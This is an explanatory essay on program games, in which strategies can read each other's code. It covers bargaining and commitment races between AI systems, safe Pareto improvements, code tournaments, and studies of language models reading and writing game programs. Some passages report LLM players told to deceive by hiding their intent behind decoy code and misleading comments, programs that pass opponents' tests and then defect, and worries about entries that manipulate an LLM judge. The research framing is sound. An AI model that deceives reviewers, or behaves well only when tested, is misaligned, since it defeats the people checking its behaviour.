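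Any program that reads its opponent's code can be adapted to a setting where it sees only a list of possible opponents and their probabilities. The adapted version adds up the probabilities of the listed programs that the original would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a set level, called its caution. If the list gives 60% to DUPOC and 40% to DefectBot, the total for an adapted DUPOC is 0.6, so it cooperates at a caution of 0.5 and defects at 0.7. Unlike the original, the adapted DUPOC can be exploited, because it may cooperate with an opponent that turns out to be DefectBot.

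Some information about an opponent's program makes no difference. Suppose each program learns only which company wrote its opponent. A player can replace a cooperative program with a defecting one from the same company, and the other program will receive the same belief and act as before. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if she can always do this, meaning that for any program she might submit, any belief it might receive and any action, there is another program that looks the same to her opponent and takes that action when it receives that belief.

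If both players have undetectable deviations, the program game has the same results as the base game, at least when players don't randomise over programs. The proof is short:

1. Take a program equilibrium in which player 1's program returns a and player 2's returns b.
2. Suppose another action, a′, would earn player 1 more against b.
3. She can submit a program that looks the same as her old one and returns a′. Player 2's program receives the same belief and still returns b.
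4. Player 1 now earns more, so the pair was not an equilibrium after all. Her action a must therefore be a best response to b, and by the same argument b is a best response to a.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. Every base-game equilibrium in which players don't randomise remains an equilibrium, just as it does when programs read each other's full code.

The theorem explains a weakness of testing. If one program has access only to another's behavior on a set of test inputs, the other player can submit a program that behaves well on those inputs and differently on all others. Tests deter this only if the program can't distinguish them from the real game. Alice has a related problem with Bobble, which could show her one program and run another. Kovařík and colleagues list fake or altered source code among the limits of their approach.

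### How much information cooperation needs

The theorem gives no general answer for cases between no information and full access to the code, so Duclaux and colleagues computed what happens in one set of eight programs. The set contains CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC, CUPOD and four programs that simulate how their opponent treats simple programs such as CooperateBot. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −1.

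They blurred each program's identity in two ways. In one, a program's belief favours programs that act like the real opponent when playing against the eight. In the other, it favours programs whose code is structured like the real opponent's. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average, assuming all eight programs are equally likely at first. A transparency of 0 means the signal reveals nothing about the opponent's identity, and 1 means it identifies the opponent.

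For each kind of signal, they tried 101 levels of transparency and nine levels of caution, and computed all the equilibria for each combination. They also simulated populations that began with random shares of the eight programs, in which programs that earned more than average became more common.

For levels of caution from 0.5 to 1, cooperation arrives abruptly. With signals about behaviour and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium is mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 an equilibrium with full cooperation appears, and every simulated population reaches it. More cautious programs need more information:

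| Caution | Transparency needed, signals about behaviour | Transparency needed, signals about code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Below the threshold, almost all populations end in mutual defection. The exceptions occur in three narrow ranges of low transparency, where populations cycle without settling when the signals are about behaviour.

At any transparency above 0, each of the eight programs produces a slightly different belief, so players can no longer deviate undetectably and the theorem doesn't apply. Cooperation still fails at low transparency because a program that cooperates above a fixed probability responds the same way despite small changes in its belief. A player who switches to DefectBot may therefore shift that belief without changing the response.

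The exact thresholds depend on the choice of programs and on an unsettled question about proofs. DUPOC's behavior against two of the simulating programs depends on whether certain proofs fit within its length limit, and the main results assume that they don't. If they do fit, full cooperation is still stable at high transparency, and populations still reach it, but there is no longer a single threshold. In that case, 41 of 1,000 simulated populations were still defecting at the end of the simulation even with full transparency, compared with none under the main assumption.

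Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether players with better information can always sustain the outcomes they could sustain with less. They can't in the password game, where being able to predict the password removes the equilibrium in which the players cooperate.

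## Who gets the larger share when many agreements are possible?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is the obvious deal for players who can read each other's programs. Other games allow many deals, and the players disagree about which is best. In Slepnev's number game from earlier, for example, two players each write a whole number from 0 to 10, and each gets the number of dollars they wrote only if the two numbers add up to at most 10.

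When a human plays a UDT agent that can simulate her, she writes 9 and the agent writes 1. To do this, she only needs to know that the agent will make the best reply to whatever she writes. She doesn't write 10 because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to let her have the 10. Soares and Fallenstein compare her position to a first-mover advantage, although neither player moves first.

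### Agent simulates predictor with two players

The human is in the Predictor's position. She reasons in general terms about an agent that can compute exactly what she does.

| | Agent simulates predictor | Number game |
|---|---|---|
| What the weaker party does | Leaves the opaque box empty | Writes 9 |
| The agent's best reply | Take both boxes | Write 1 |
| What the agent gets | $1,000 | $1 |

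A commenter on *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* believes that Drescher arrived at his problem by simplifying one about bargaining. In the bargaining problem, the human wants as much of the $10 as the agent's rule allows. The simplification removes this conflict of interest, because the Predictor gains nothing by leaving the box empty and fills it for any agent that it can tell will take one box.

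An agent that picks its policy before simulating the human can choose how to reply to each number. Suppose she can work out its policy and writes whatever earns her the most:

| Agent's policy | Human writes | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Make the best reply | 9 | $1 |
| Always write 5 | 5 | $5 |
| Always write 9 | 1 | $9 |

Policy selection therefore recommends always writing 9, which gives the agent the advantage the human had before, rather than an even split. This is risky because the human may write 9 without working out the agent's policy. If she does so with probability p, always writing 9 earns the agent 9(1 − p) on average, while making the best reply earns 1. Always writing 9 earns more on average if p is below 8/9, but both get nothing whenever she writes 9 too.

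### Why every division can be stable

Any two numbers that add up to 10 form a Nash equilibrium of the number game, because a player who raises her number gets nothing and one who lowers it gets less. Two 10s are also an equilibrium, since neither player can gain by changing only her own number. Either player can hold the other to $0 by writing 10, so the minmax payoff is 0, and the folk theorem for program games allows every division of the $10 without favouring any of them.

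Players who read each other's code can still fail to agree. Suppose both use Tennenholtz's text-comparing method, but player 1 submits a program that gives her $6 and player 2 $4, while player 2 submits one that does the reverse. Each program writes 10 as a punishment if the other program's text differs from its own. If both players had submitted the same one of these programs, they would have been in equilibrium. Because the texts differ, both programs write 10 and the players get nothing.

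Two programs that always write 6 also earn nothing, since 12 is over the limit. Yet each player may have had a good reason to submit such a program. Suppose she thinks the other program will write 6 with probability p and 4 otherwise. Writing 4 earns her $4 for certain, and writing 6 earns her $6(1 − p) on average, which is more than $4 if p is below ⅓. If both players put p at ¼, both submit a program that writes 6.

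This pair of programs is a subjective equilibrium, meaning each program is best according to its own player's beliefs, which can be wrong. Most results about program games don't cover this kind of failure because they concern Nash equilibria, where each player's program is the best reply to the program the other actually submits.

### The race to commit

A player who expects her opponent to give way has a reason to commit to a high demand before the opponent does. In the game of Chicken, for example, the first driver to throw away her steering wheel wins, because the other driver's best reply is to swerve. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that racing to commit first can lead to disaster. He considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will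 itself give in to a credible threat.

"First" here means before learning about the other agent's commitments, not earlier in clock time. An agent adapts to the commitments it already knows about when it makes its own, so it can gain by committing before it thinks much about the other side. Policy selection has the same difficulty with timing. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, before the agent knows what they will lead to.

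Both sides can commit without knowing the other's commitment, even if both mean well. In one of his examples, two AI systems each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying differently. One objects to any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, which is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could have got.

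These solutions can conflict. Suppose A and B are dividing $10, but B can use at most $5. The Nash solution gives them $5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of its maximum, which is $6.67 for A and $3.33 for B. If A insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B on the Nash solution, their demands add up to $11.67, and each thinks the other is demanding more than its fair share.

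Kokotajlo doesn't claim that this is the likely outcome, and he is unsure how serious the problem is. One objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that they do happen, especially where no one enforces order, and that software agents could make much more credible commitments by changing their own code. People find it hard to bind themselves in this way. For example, a friend of his used to threaten as a toddler to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but she couldn't commit to it.

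### Can better commitments prevent a clash?

One proposed defence is to avoid simulating the other side until one has committed. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, originally relied on this defence to argue that the problem was easy. Within days its author reported a possibly fatal flaw and retreated to the weaker claim that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster. Committing without looking at the other side's commitment also doesn't make the two commitments compatible.

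A more promising reply is to make the commitment depend on the other player's program. For example, a program could write 4 if its opponent always writes 6, and write 6 otherwise. It gets $4 from an opponent that always writes 6, and $6 from one that writes 4. But a player who expects to face this program does best by submitting one that always writes 6. If both players expect to face it, both submit programs that always write 6, and both get nothing.

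*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes the same problem with two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. If verifying what the other has done takes time, both may lock in their demands before learning that they are incompatible. Each could promise to back down in that case, but might worry that the other would exploit the promise by demanding more.

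A program can discourage high demands by accepting them only some of the time. Suppose it writes 5 against a 5, but against a 9 it writes 1 with probability 0.55 and 10 otherwise. An opponent who writes 9 expects 0.55 × $9 = $4.95, slightly less than she would get by writing 5. Against a 6, the program can write 4 with probability 0.8, which gives the opponent an average of $4.80 and its own player $3.20. This is probably better than always giving way or always refusing, because it deters greed and also limits the damage when two players disagree about what is fair. But it deters only an opponent who takes it into account before committing. If she has already committed to 9 because she expected every opponent to give way, both sides will still get nothing 45% of the time.

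### Making a clash less costly

The players could agree on what happens when their demands are incompatible, instead of preventing such demands. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced *safe* Pareto improvements, which change how all the players act and leave none of them worse off than under their original strategies, whatever those strategies were. They considered people who have delegates play for them and can't assign probabilities to what the delegates will do.

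For example, two countries about to fight over territory could hold a lottery for it instead, giving each country the same chance of winning as it would have in the war. Neither country has to accept the other's view of a fair division, and both avoid the losses from fighting.

Surrogate goals are an earlier form of the idea. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post. In the blackmail case described earlier, a researcher threatens to release a virus that would cost both him and a wealthy AI agent $150 million. Suppose the agent adopts a new goal and cares as much about keeping some worthless file as about keeping the money. The researcher would rather threaten the file, since he loses nothing by deleting it. He has no reason to change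 his demand if the agent gives in to this threat exactly as often as it would have to an equally credible threat of the virus. If the agent refuses, the researcher deletes the file instead of releasing the virus, and neither of them loses any money.

### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, drop the assumption that players can't assign probabilities. Their players have beliefs about which programs they might face and choose the program with the highest expected payoff. In the paper's main example, two people each send an AI assistant to arrange a meeting, which takes place only if both assistants choose the same slot:

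| What the assistants choose | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

If each player expects the other to give way, player 1 submits "always Slot 1", player 2 submits "always Slot 2", and they never meet. Each could instead put her program inside a renegotiation program, which treats it as a default and does the following:

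1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it plays its default.
2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that result, it plays its part of the improvement.
4. Otherwise, it does what its default would have done against the other default.

If both programs propose Slot 3 whenever their default demands clash, each player gets 1 instead of nothing. The default demands stay the same.

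This is better for both players afterwards, but each also needs a reason to submit such a program. An opponent might treat willingness to renegotiate as weakness and bargain harder. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assume each player is certain that, if the two programs don't end up renegotiating, her opponent's program will treat hers exactly as it would have treated her default. A program that renegotiates then gets her either the same result as her default or a better one, so she does at least as well in expectation by submitting it, even if she is wrong about which programs her opponent is likely to submit. For players to choose such programs, they must also prefer to renegotiate when it makes no difference to their expected payoff.

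### Which improvement should they choose?

The players could still disagree about the improvement. Player 1 might propose Slot 1 whenever the defaults clash, and player 2 might propose Slot 2, so their proposals would clash too.

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by having each program list several acceptable outcomes. If the lists overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap, making sure that no other outcome there is better for both players. A program's list can depend on the other program, so a player can offer a fallback to one opponent and withhold it from another who would have agreed to something better for the player.

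The result guarantees each player at least her lowest payoff from any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can gain without someone else losing. Here the efficient outcomes are Slot 1, Slot 2 and lotteries between them. Player 1 does worst under Slot 2 and player 2 does worst under Slot 1, with a payoff of 1 in each case. So each player is guaranteed 1, which is what she would get by accepting the other's preferred slot.

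To get this guarantee, player 1 adds to her list the outcomes that give player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 at least 1. Player 2 does the same with the roles reversed, so both lists contain the outcome where each gets 1. Player 1 must believe that player 2 won't respond by withdrawing outcomes that player 1 likes better. That belief is plausible because the added outcomes give player 2 only what she would get by accepting Slot 1, so she gains nothing by withdrawing Slot 1 to get one of them. If player 1 also offered a lottery worth 2 to each player, player 2 might withdraw Slot 1 to get it.

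In the number game, the guarantee doesn't help. One player getting the whole $10 is an efficient outcome, so the least that either can get in an efficient outcome is $0, which is also what they get when their demands clash. The method helps when a clash is worse than giving way, as in a war. It limits the players' losses when they fail to agree but doesn't determine who gets the larger share, and DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players may do no better than the guarantee.

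### Does a safety net encourage higher demands?

If a clash becomes less costly, players may risk one more often. Suppose a clash in the number game costs each player $5, and that renegotiation would remove this cost. A player thinks there is a ¼ chance that her opponent will write 6, and otherwise expects a 4:

| | Writes 4 | Writes 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Clash costs $5 | $4 | ¾ × $6 − ¼ × $5 = $3.25 |
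| Clash costs nothing | $4 | ¾ × $6 = $4.50 |

Because of the safety net, she writes 6 instead of 4. An opponent who writes 6 then gets nothing instead of $6, so he may refuse to take part.

DiGiovanni considers two conditions that an opponent might insist on. The weaker is that a player's demand must not depend on whether her opponent takes part. The stronger is that it must also equal what she would have demanded had she known beforehand that he would not take part. An agent that demands 60% from everyone, but would have demanded 50% without the prospect of a safety net, meets only the weaker condition. The player who switches from 4 to 6 also meets only the weaker one, because she chooses her number before learning what her opponent submitted. The weaker condition is enough for the 2024 results, given their assumptions about beliefs, but researchers disagree about whether it would satisfy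 real opponents.

DiGiovanni also reports a flaw in the 2024 method for choosing among improvements. The method offers the fallback to any opponent that uses the same kind of program, even one that bargains harder, so an opponent risks little by bargaining harder. He thinks making the offer conditional would fix this, but he has not yet confirmed it formally. The assumption about punishment could also fail if players judge each other by rough signs, such as whether a program renegotiates at all, instead of reading the whole program.

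Another difficulty is that each player must be able to verify how the others' programs would have behaved in different circumstances. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can check only afterwards. They find efficient ways to decide, in some cases, whether such an improvement exists, and show that deciding this is computationally hard in others.

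DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements in most cases without special encouragement. But he worries that early systems or their developers might accidentally rule these improvements out. For example, a rule that an AI system may never change its values without human approval would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal when no human could be reached.

### When one side has a secret

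So far, both players have known all the payoffs. Bargaining can also fail because one side knows something the other doesn't. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 10, and a war would reduce each country's payoff by 1, whoever wins. Country B is equally likely to be strong, with an 80% chance of winning, or weak, with a 20% chance, and only B knows which it is.

A strong B expects 8 − 1 = 7 from war and a weak B expects 2 − 1 = 1. Country A can make one offer. If A offers 7, B accepts either way and A keeps 3. If A offers 1, a weak B accepts and a strong B fights, so A expects ½ × 9 + ½ × 1 = 5. A therefore offers 1, and the two countries go to war half the time.

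B could avoid the war by proving its strength, but suppose the proof would reveal its battle plans and cut its chance of winning to 50%. War would then be worth only 4 to B, so A could offer 4 instead of 7. A strong B that expects this will not prove its strength.

Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton proposed a remedy in 2023, in which a program discloses private information only if the other program will use it in an agreed way. B's program could read A's and reveal B's strength only if A's program will then offer 7.5 to a strong B and 1.5 to a weak one. There is then no war, and each type of B gains 0.5. A expects ½ × 2.5 + ½ × 8.5 = 5.5, also a gain of 0.5.

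DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for games with this kind of disclosure that gives conditions under which players can reach efficient outcomes despite their private information. Like other folk theorems, it allows many divisions. A and B could agree on 7.2 and 1.2, or on 7.8 and 1.8, and they could clash over which to choose. DiGiovanni and colleagues expect that safe Pareto improvements could also work when players have private information, but they leave the construction to later work.

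## What happens when people and language models write the programs?

A folk theorem shows which sets of programs are stable once players have submitted them, but not whether anyone would write such programs without knowing who their opponents will be. Tournaments test this with programs that people submit, and since 2025 researchers have also had language models write programs or interpret strategies.

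### The 2013 tournament

The LessWrong user AlexMennen ran a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in 2013 with a prize of half a bitcoin. Each entry was a Scheme function that received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C or D. Each program played every other program once. A program that crashed or ran out of time got the payoff of a cooperator, while its opponent got the payoff of someone facing a defector, so nobody could gain by failing to answer.

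Twenty-one people or teams entered. According to *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results*, the top three programs all ignored their opponent's code and chose at random. But luck had a large effect on a single run. Three people had submitted the same CooperateBot, and their scores were 24, 26 and 28. A commenter then ran the tournament another 100 times and got a different order:

| Entrant | Original score | Average of 100 reruns | What the program did |
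|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | 39 | 34.95 | Defected 80% of the time, at random |
| rpglover64 | 38 | 32.03 | Cooperated or defected with equal chance |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | 36 | 32.48 | The same |
| selbram | 34 | 36.15 | Ran its opponent, but defected in every game of the original run |
| Quinn | 33 | 37.08 | Cooperated with the CooperateBots and defected against everyone else |

Quinn's program did well by passing other entrants' tests. The tournament announcement included a sample entry that runs its opponent against CooperateBot and cooperates if the opponent does. Several entrants used similar tests. To fool these tests, Quinn's program cooperated with CooperateBot, then defected in the real game. It also waited nine seconds before defecting, so an opponent that ran it twice would time out and get 0 instead of 1.

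Other entrants relied on the wording of their opponents' code. The program that came last cooperated if its opponent's code contained the word "quine", or if it contained neither "eval" nor "thread". Another entrant noticed that his own simple program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself, but didn't bother to change it. BloodyShrimp's program defected if its opponent's code changed length between simulations. It was meant to exploit programs that simulate their opponents against a simplified copy of themselves, but it actually exploited simpler programs that ran tests like the sample entry's.

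More ambitious entries suffered from bugs and from wrong guesses about the other entries. One entrant adapted PrudentBot, but his program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran other code. He had also removed the check that would have let it exploit CooperateBots, because he expected other programs to punish such exploitation. The author of selbram's program expected many opponents that simulate each other, and therefore a lot of mutual cooperation. But three CooperateBots and four random programs made up a third of the field, and nothing in their code made it worthwhile to cooperate with them.

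The tournament therefore provides little evidence about how well a program can reason from code. Many entrants didn't know Scheme, and they had no chance to learn from a previous round. The tournament does show that mutual cooperation is hard to reach when people write their programs separately. Even in the reruns, the two best programs defected against almost every opponent.

### Simulation without source code

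In a second LessWrong tournament, in 2014, programs could predict each other more easily. They could run their opponent from any history of play they chose, though they could not read its code. Each match lasted 100 rounds, with a limit of five seconds per move. At each stage, every program played every other and the lower-scoring half dropped out. The organiser ran the whole tournament 1,000 times.

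Of the eleven programs, CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot tied for first place, ahead of VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot. In 963 of the 1,000 runs, these three reached the final together, cooperated in every round and tied. Each used simulation to find out whether its opponent would punish a defection, and cooperated if so. Pip, which sorted its opponents into types using almost 500 lines of code, never survived the first stage.

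Repeated play can sustain cooperation without simulation, so this result may not be due to simulation. The program SimHatingTitForTat never simulated anyone and had the second-highest average score in the first stage. DavidMonRoBot's author thought plain tit for tat would have done about as well. Simulation mattered more near the end of a match, when few rounds were left to punish a defector. TatForTit won 32 runs outright by cooperating with DavidMonRoBot until the second-to-last round and then defecting.

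A later tournament on the prediction-market site Manifold again let programs read each other's code, but limited each one to 240 characters of JavaScript. Programs returned 1 to cooperate and 0 to defect, and one entry counted the ones and zeros in its opponent's code. With so little space, a crude check of the text may be the best an entrant can do, so the format mostly tests how well entrants guess what others will write.

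### Can language models predict what a program will do?

A language model can read code without running it or searching for a proof. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, measured how well twelve models do this. They gave the models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They then ran the programs to get the right answers.

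To see whether the models were just recognising famous strategies by name, the researchers also tested them on two altered versions of the code. The first removed the comments and replaced the names of the strategies. The second also scrambled the names of variables and functions. The table gives the share of correct answers. The researchers told all the models to think step by step except o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length by default.

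| Model | Original code | Strategy names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 83.8% | 83.8% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 83.4% | 87.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder (32B) | 83.0% | 80.1% | 75.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
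| GPT-4.1 Nano | 82.2% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 80.1% | 78.4% | 72.2% |
| Mistral Small (24B) | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

Step-by-step reasoning greatly improved accuracy. Without it, Mistral Small got 40.2% right on the original code, worse than a coin toss. The models also did worse on the 85 programs that make random choices than on the 154 that don't. All twelve models date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores probably understate what models can do at the end of 2026.

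The small drop on scrambled code is good evidence that the better models follow a program's logic. They may still recognise a familiar strategy such as tit for tat from its structure, which scrambling the names leaves intact. The question is also easier than the one a player faces in a program game, because it covers only how a program treats an unconditional cooperator. Quinn's program would have passed that test while defecting against almost everyone else.

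### Programs written to instructions

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner next had Kimi K2 write programs that play each other. Each pair of players met ten times. Before each meeting, the model saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far, wrote a plan in English, and turned the plan into Python. The new program could read its opponent's current code during play. The researchers ran this series of ten meetings ten times for each pair.

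The players differed only in their instructions. One type had to maximise its score. A cooperative type had to maximise its score without deceiving or harming its opponent, though it could defend itself. A deceptive type could mislead its opponent, including in how it wrote its code.

They played two games, a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In the Coin Game, two players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for any coin, but if it is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2. A player cooperates by leaving the opponent's coins alone.

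All three types scored best against the cooperative type. The deceptive type exploited the cooperative type to some extent but did not do much better than its opponents overall. The researchers had another model, GPT-4o, classify each program by comparing it with the opponent's previous one. It classified only 9.9% of the programs written after the first meeting as showing no reaction to the opponent. Cooperative players mostly wrote defences and rarely tried to exploit anyone. Deceptive players made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency.

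These frequencies don't measure how often a model would choose to deceive, because the instructions invited it to. GPT-4o also read the private plans, so it could label a program a feint based on its plan. In one example, a deceptive player in the Coin Game planned to predict its opponent's next move and hide this behind a decoy function and misleading comments. The finished program predicts the move but contains no decoy function or comments.

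The programs also inspected their opponent's code most in the first meeting and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and converged on versions of tit for tat, which responds only to past moves. The model still used the opponent's earlier code when it wrote the next program, but most of the cooperation could have come from repeated play and a well-known strategy. In the Coin Game, which has no equally famous solution, the programs grew more complicated.

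Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to simulate populations in which a type spreads if it earns more than average. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers always took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on all cooperative or all deceptive players, depending on its initial mix of types. They call these results approximate program equilibria, but the simulation compares only three sets of instructions, not every program a player could submit.

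In another experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs, which is a looser version of CliqueBot's rule. Two copies of the model wrote their programs separately, and the programs played 20 rounds against each other. Over ten games, they cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the previous round. But the prompt had suggested starting with cooperation and using tit for tat when the comparison was unclear, and two programs that only started with cooperation and played tit for tat would always cooperate.

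### Strategies in plain language

If a language model can read a strategy, the strategy doesn't have to be a program. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces code with short English texts. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally with the other player or keeps them all. A language model reads both players' texts and decides which choice the dictator's text implies. Each text serves as the dictator's strategy against every text, including itself, so nine texts produce 81 decisions.

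A player who receives v units scores ln(1 + v), so each extra unit adds less than the last. Sharing gives both players ln 31 = 3.43, and taking gives the dictator ln 61 = 4.11 and the other player nothing. Sharing therefore lowers the dictator's score by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43. Sharing with five others raises a text's total score if it leads one more text to share with it.

*The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, an earlier call for entries, invited anyone to submit a text and named Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. For the tournament in the paper, Glass used nine short texts, about 500 words in total, and Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge:

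| Text | When it shares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | If the recipient would share with it | 59.055 |
| Cooperation coalition | With cooperators, unless they also share with selfish players | 59.005 |
| Chivalry | If the recipient would share with someone who always shares | 57.651 |
| Conditional cooperator | With others that reward cooperation | 56.298 |
| Anti-exploiter | With texts that seem kind or cooperative | 55.621 |
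| Universalizability | If copies of the recipient would share with each other | 55.621 |
| Intelligence | If the recipient's choice depends on whom it meets | 52.864 |
| Generous | Always | 48.076 |
| Selfish | Never | 40.432 |

The texts that always do the same thing came last, and Glass concludes that conditional cooperation is robust when strategies are visible. The winner, though, depends on which texts are entered. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous, which shares with it anyway. A second copy of Generous would have added 0.68 more to Cooperation coalition's score than to Mirror's, enough to overturn Mirror's lead of 0.05.

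Two texts that both reward cooperation can also conflict over how to treat a third. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous because Generous supports selfish players. Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from Generous, so it and Cooperation coalition take from each other. Glass simulated populations in which successful texts spread quickly, starting from 2,000 random mixtures. From about 80% of these, Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator each ended up with a third of the population. From the rest, Chivalry and Generous both survived, while Cooperation coalition almost disappeared.

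The most important ambiguity arises when Mirror meets its own copy. Each shares if the other would, so both sharing and both taking fit the text. CopyBot, which has the same rule, never returns an answer against itself, and FairBot needs Löb's theorem to reach one. The language model chose sharing, reasoning that tit-for-tat players cooperate and that the text sounded cooperative. Glass defends this choice as what the author probably intended, but accepts that logic alone doesn't require it.

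If the judge had decided that two Mirrors take from each other, Universalizability would have taken from Mirror, and Mirror would have taken from it in return. With no other changes, Mirror would have lost 2.76 points in each of its pairings with itself and Universalizability, scored about 53.5 and dropped from first place to fifth.

Glass had two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, judge the same texts. They agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, respectively. The disagreements were over borderline cases, such as whether Anti-exploiter counts as supporting selfish players. The agreement makes the results less dependent on one model, but all three may have learned the same lesson about tit for tat from similar books and articles. If players brought their own judges, those judges could also interpret an ambiguous text differently.

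A commenter on the call for entries worried that the best strategy would be to write a text that manipulates the judge. The organiser replied that he reviewed entries by hand and rejected clear attempts. He also thought that tournaments between programs had proved unworkable, because a program complex enough to analyse others is too hard for the others to analyse. Glass cites the random winners of 2013 in support. In the 100 reruns, however, two programs that did respond to their opponents came out ahead, which weakens that example. Still, writing entries in plain language lets people without programming skills take part, and a judge can recognise the same idea in different words, which CliqueBot can't.

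### Learning with visible numbers

Neural networks learn by making small changes to numerical settings, called parameters. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, a paper listed at the machine-learning conference ICML, study a simple version of a program game for such learners. Each player chooses one number. The probability that she cooperates depends on both players' numbers:

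probability of cooperating = σ(own number + γ × other player's number)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The coupling γ determines how strongly a player responds to the other's number. If γ is 0, she ignores it. Each player repeatedly adjusts her own number in whichever direction raises her payoff.

In the 2, 0, 3, 1 table, a player's payoff is 1 + 2p₂ − p₁, where p₁ is her probability of cooperating and p₂ is the other player's. Suppose both numbers are 0, so both players cooperate half the time:

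1. The slope of σ at 0 is ¼. If player 1 raises her number by a small amount x, her own probability rises by about x/4, which costs her x/4.
2. The other player's probability rises by about γx/4, which is worth 2γx/4 to her.
3. She gains if 2γ is greater than 1, so the threshold is γ = ½.

At γ = 0.6, she loses 0.025 and gains 0.030 by raising her number by 0.1, so selfish learning moves towards cooperation. At γ = 0.4, she loses the same 0.025 but gains only 0.020, so learning moves towards defection.

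For other symmetric games, let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. The threshold is then

γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S)

provided the bottom line is positive. With the payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 that Todorov and colleagues use for the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is 3/7, or about 0.43. They simulated learning from 20 starting points near the middle in each of four games, and the switch to cooperation came close to the predicted value.

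The threshold gives only the direction in which learning starts and doesn't guarantee that the players end in equilibrium. Todorov and colleagues limit each number to between −5 and 5. At γ = 0.7, well above both thresholds, two players with the number 5 almost always cooperate. If one switches to −5, she cooperates only 18% of the time while the other still cooperates 82% of the time. In the 2, 0, 3, 1 table, this raises her payoff from 2 to about 2.46. Learning in small steps doesn't find this switch, because she would have to lower her number a long way before her payoff rose. At γ = 1.5, the switch would make the other player defect most of the time, and two 5s are an equilibrium.

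The designer of this model decides in advance how each player responds to the other's number, whereas players in a program game choose their own responses. The players in this model also don't reason about code. In a version with small neural networks, Todorov and colleagues let the players learn the coupling as well. Players that started with a coupling of 1.5 learned to cooperate. Those that started with no coupling did not reliably develop it, and the networks learning from similarity scores had the same difficulty.
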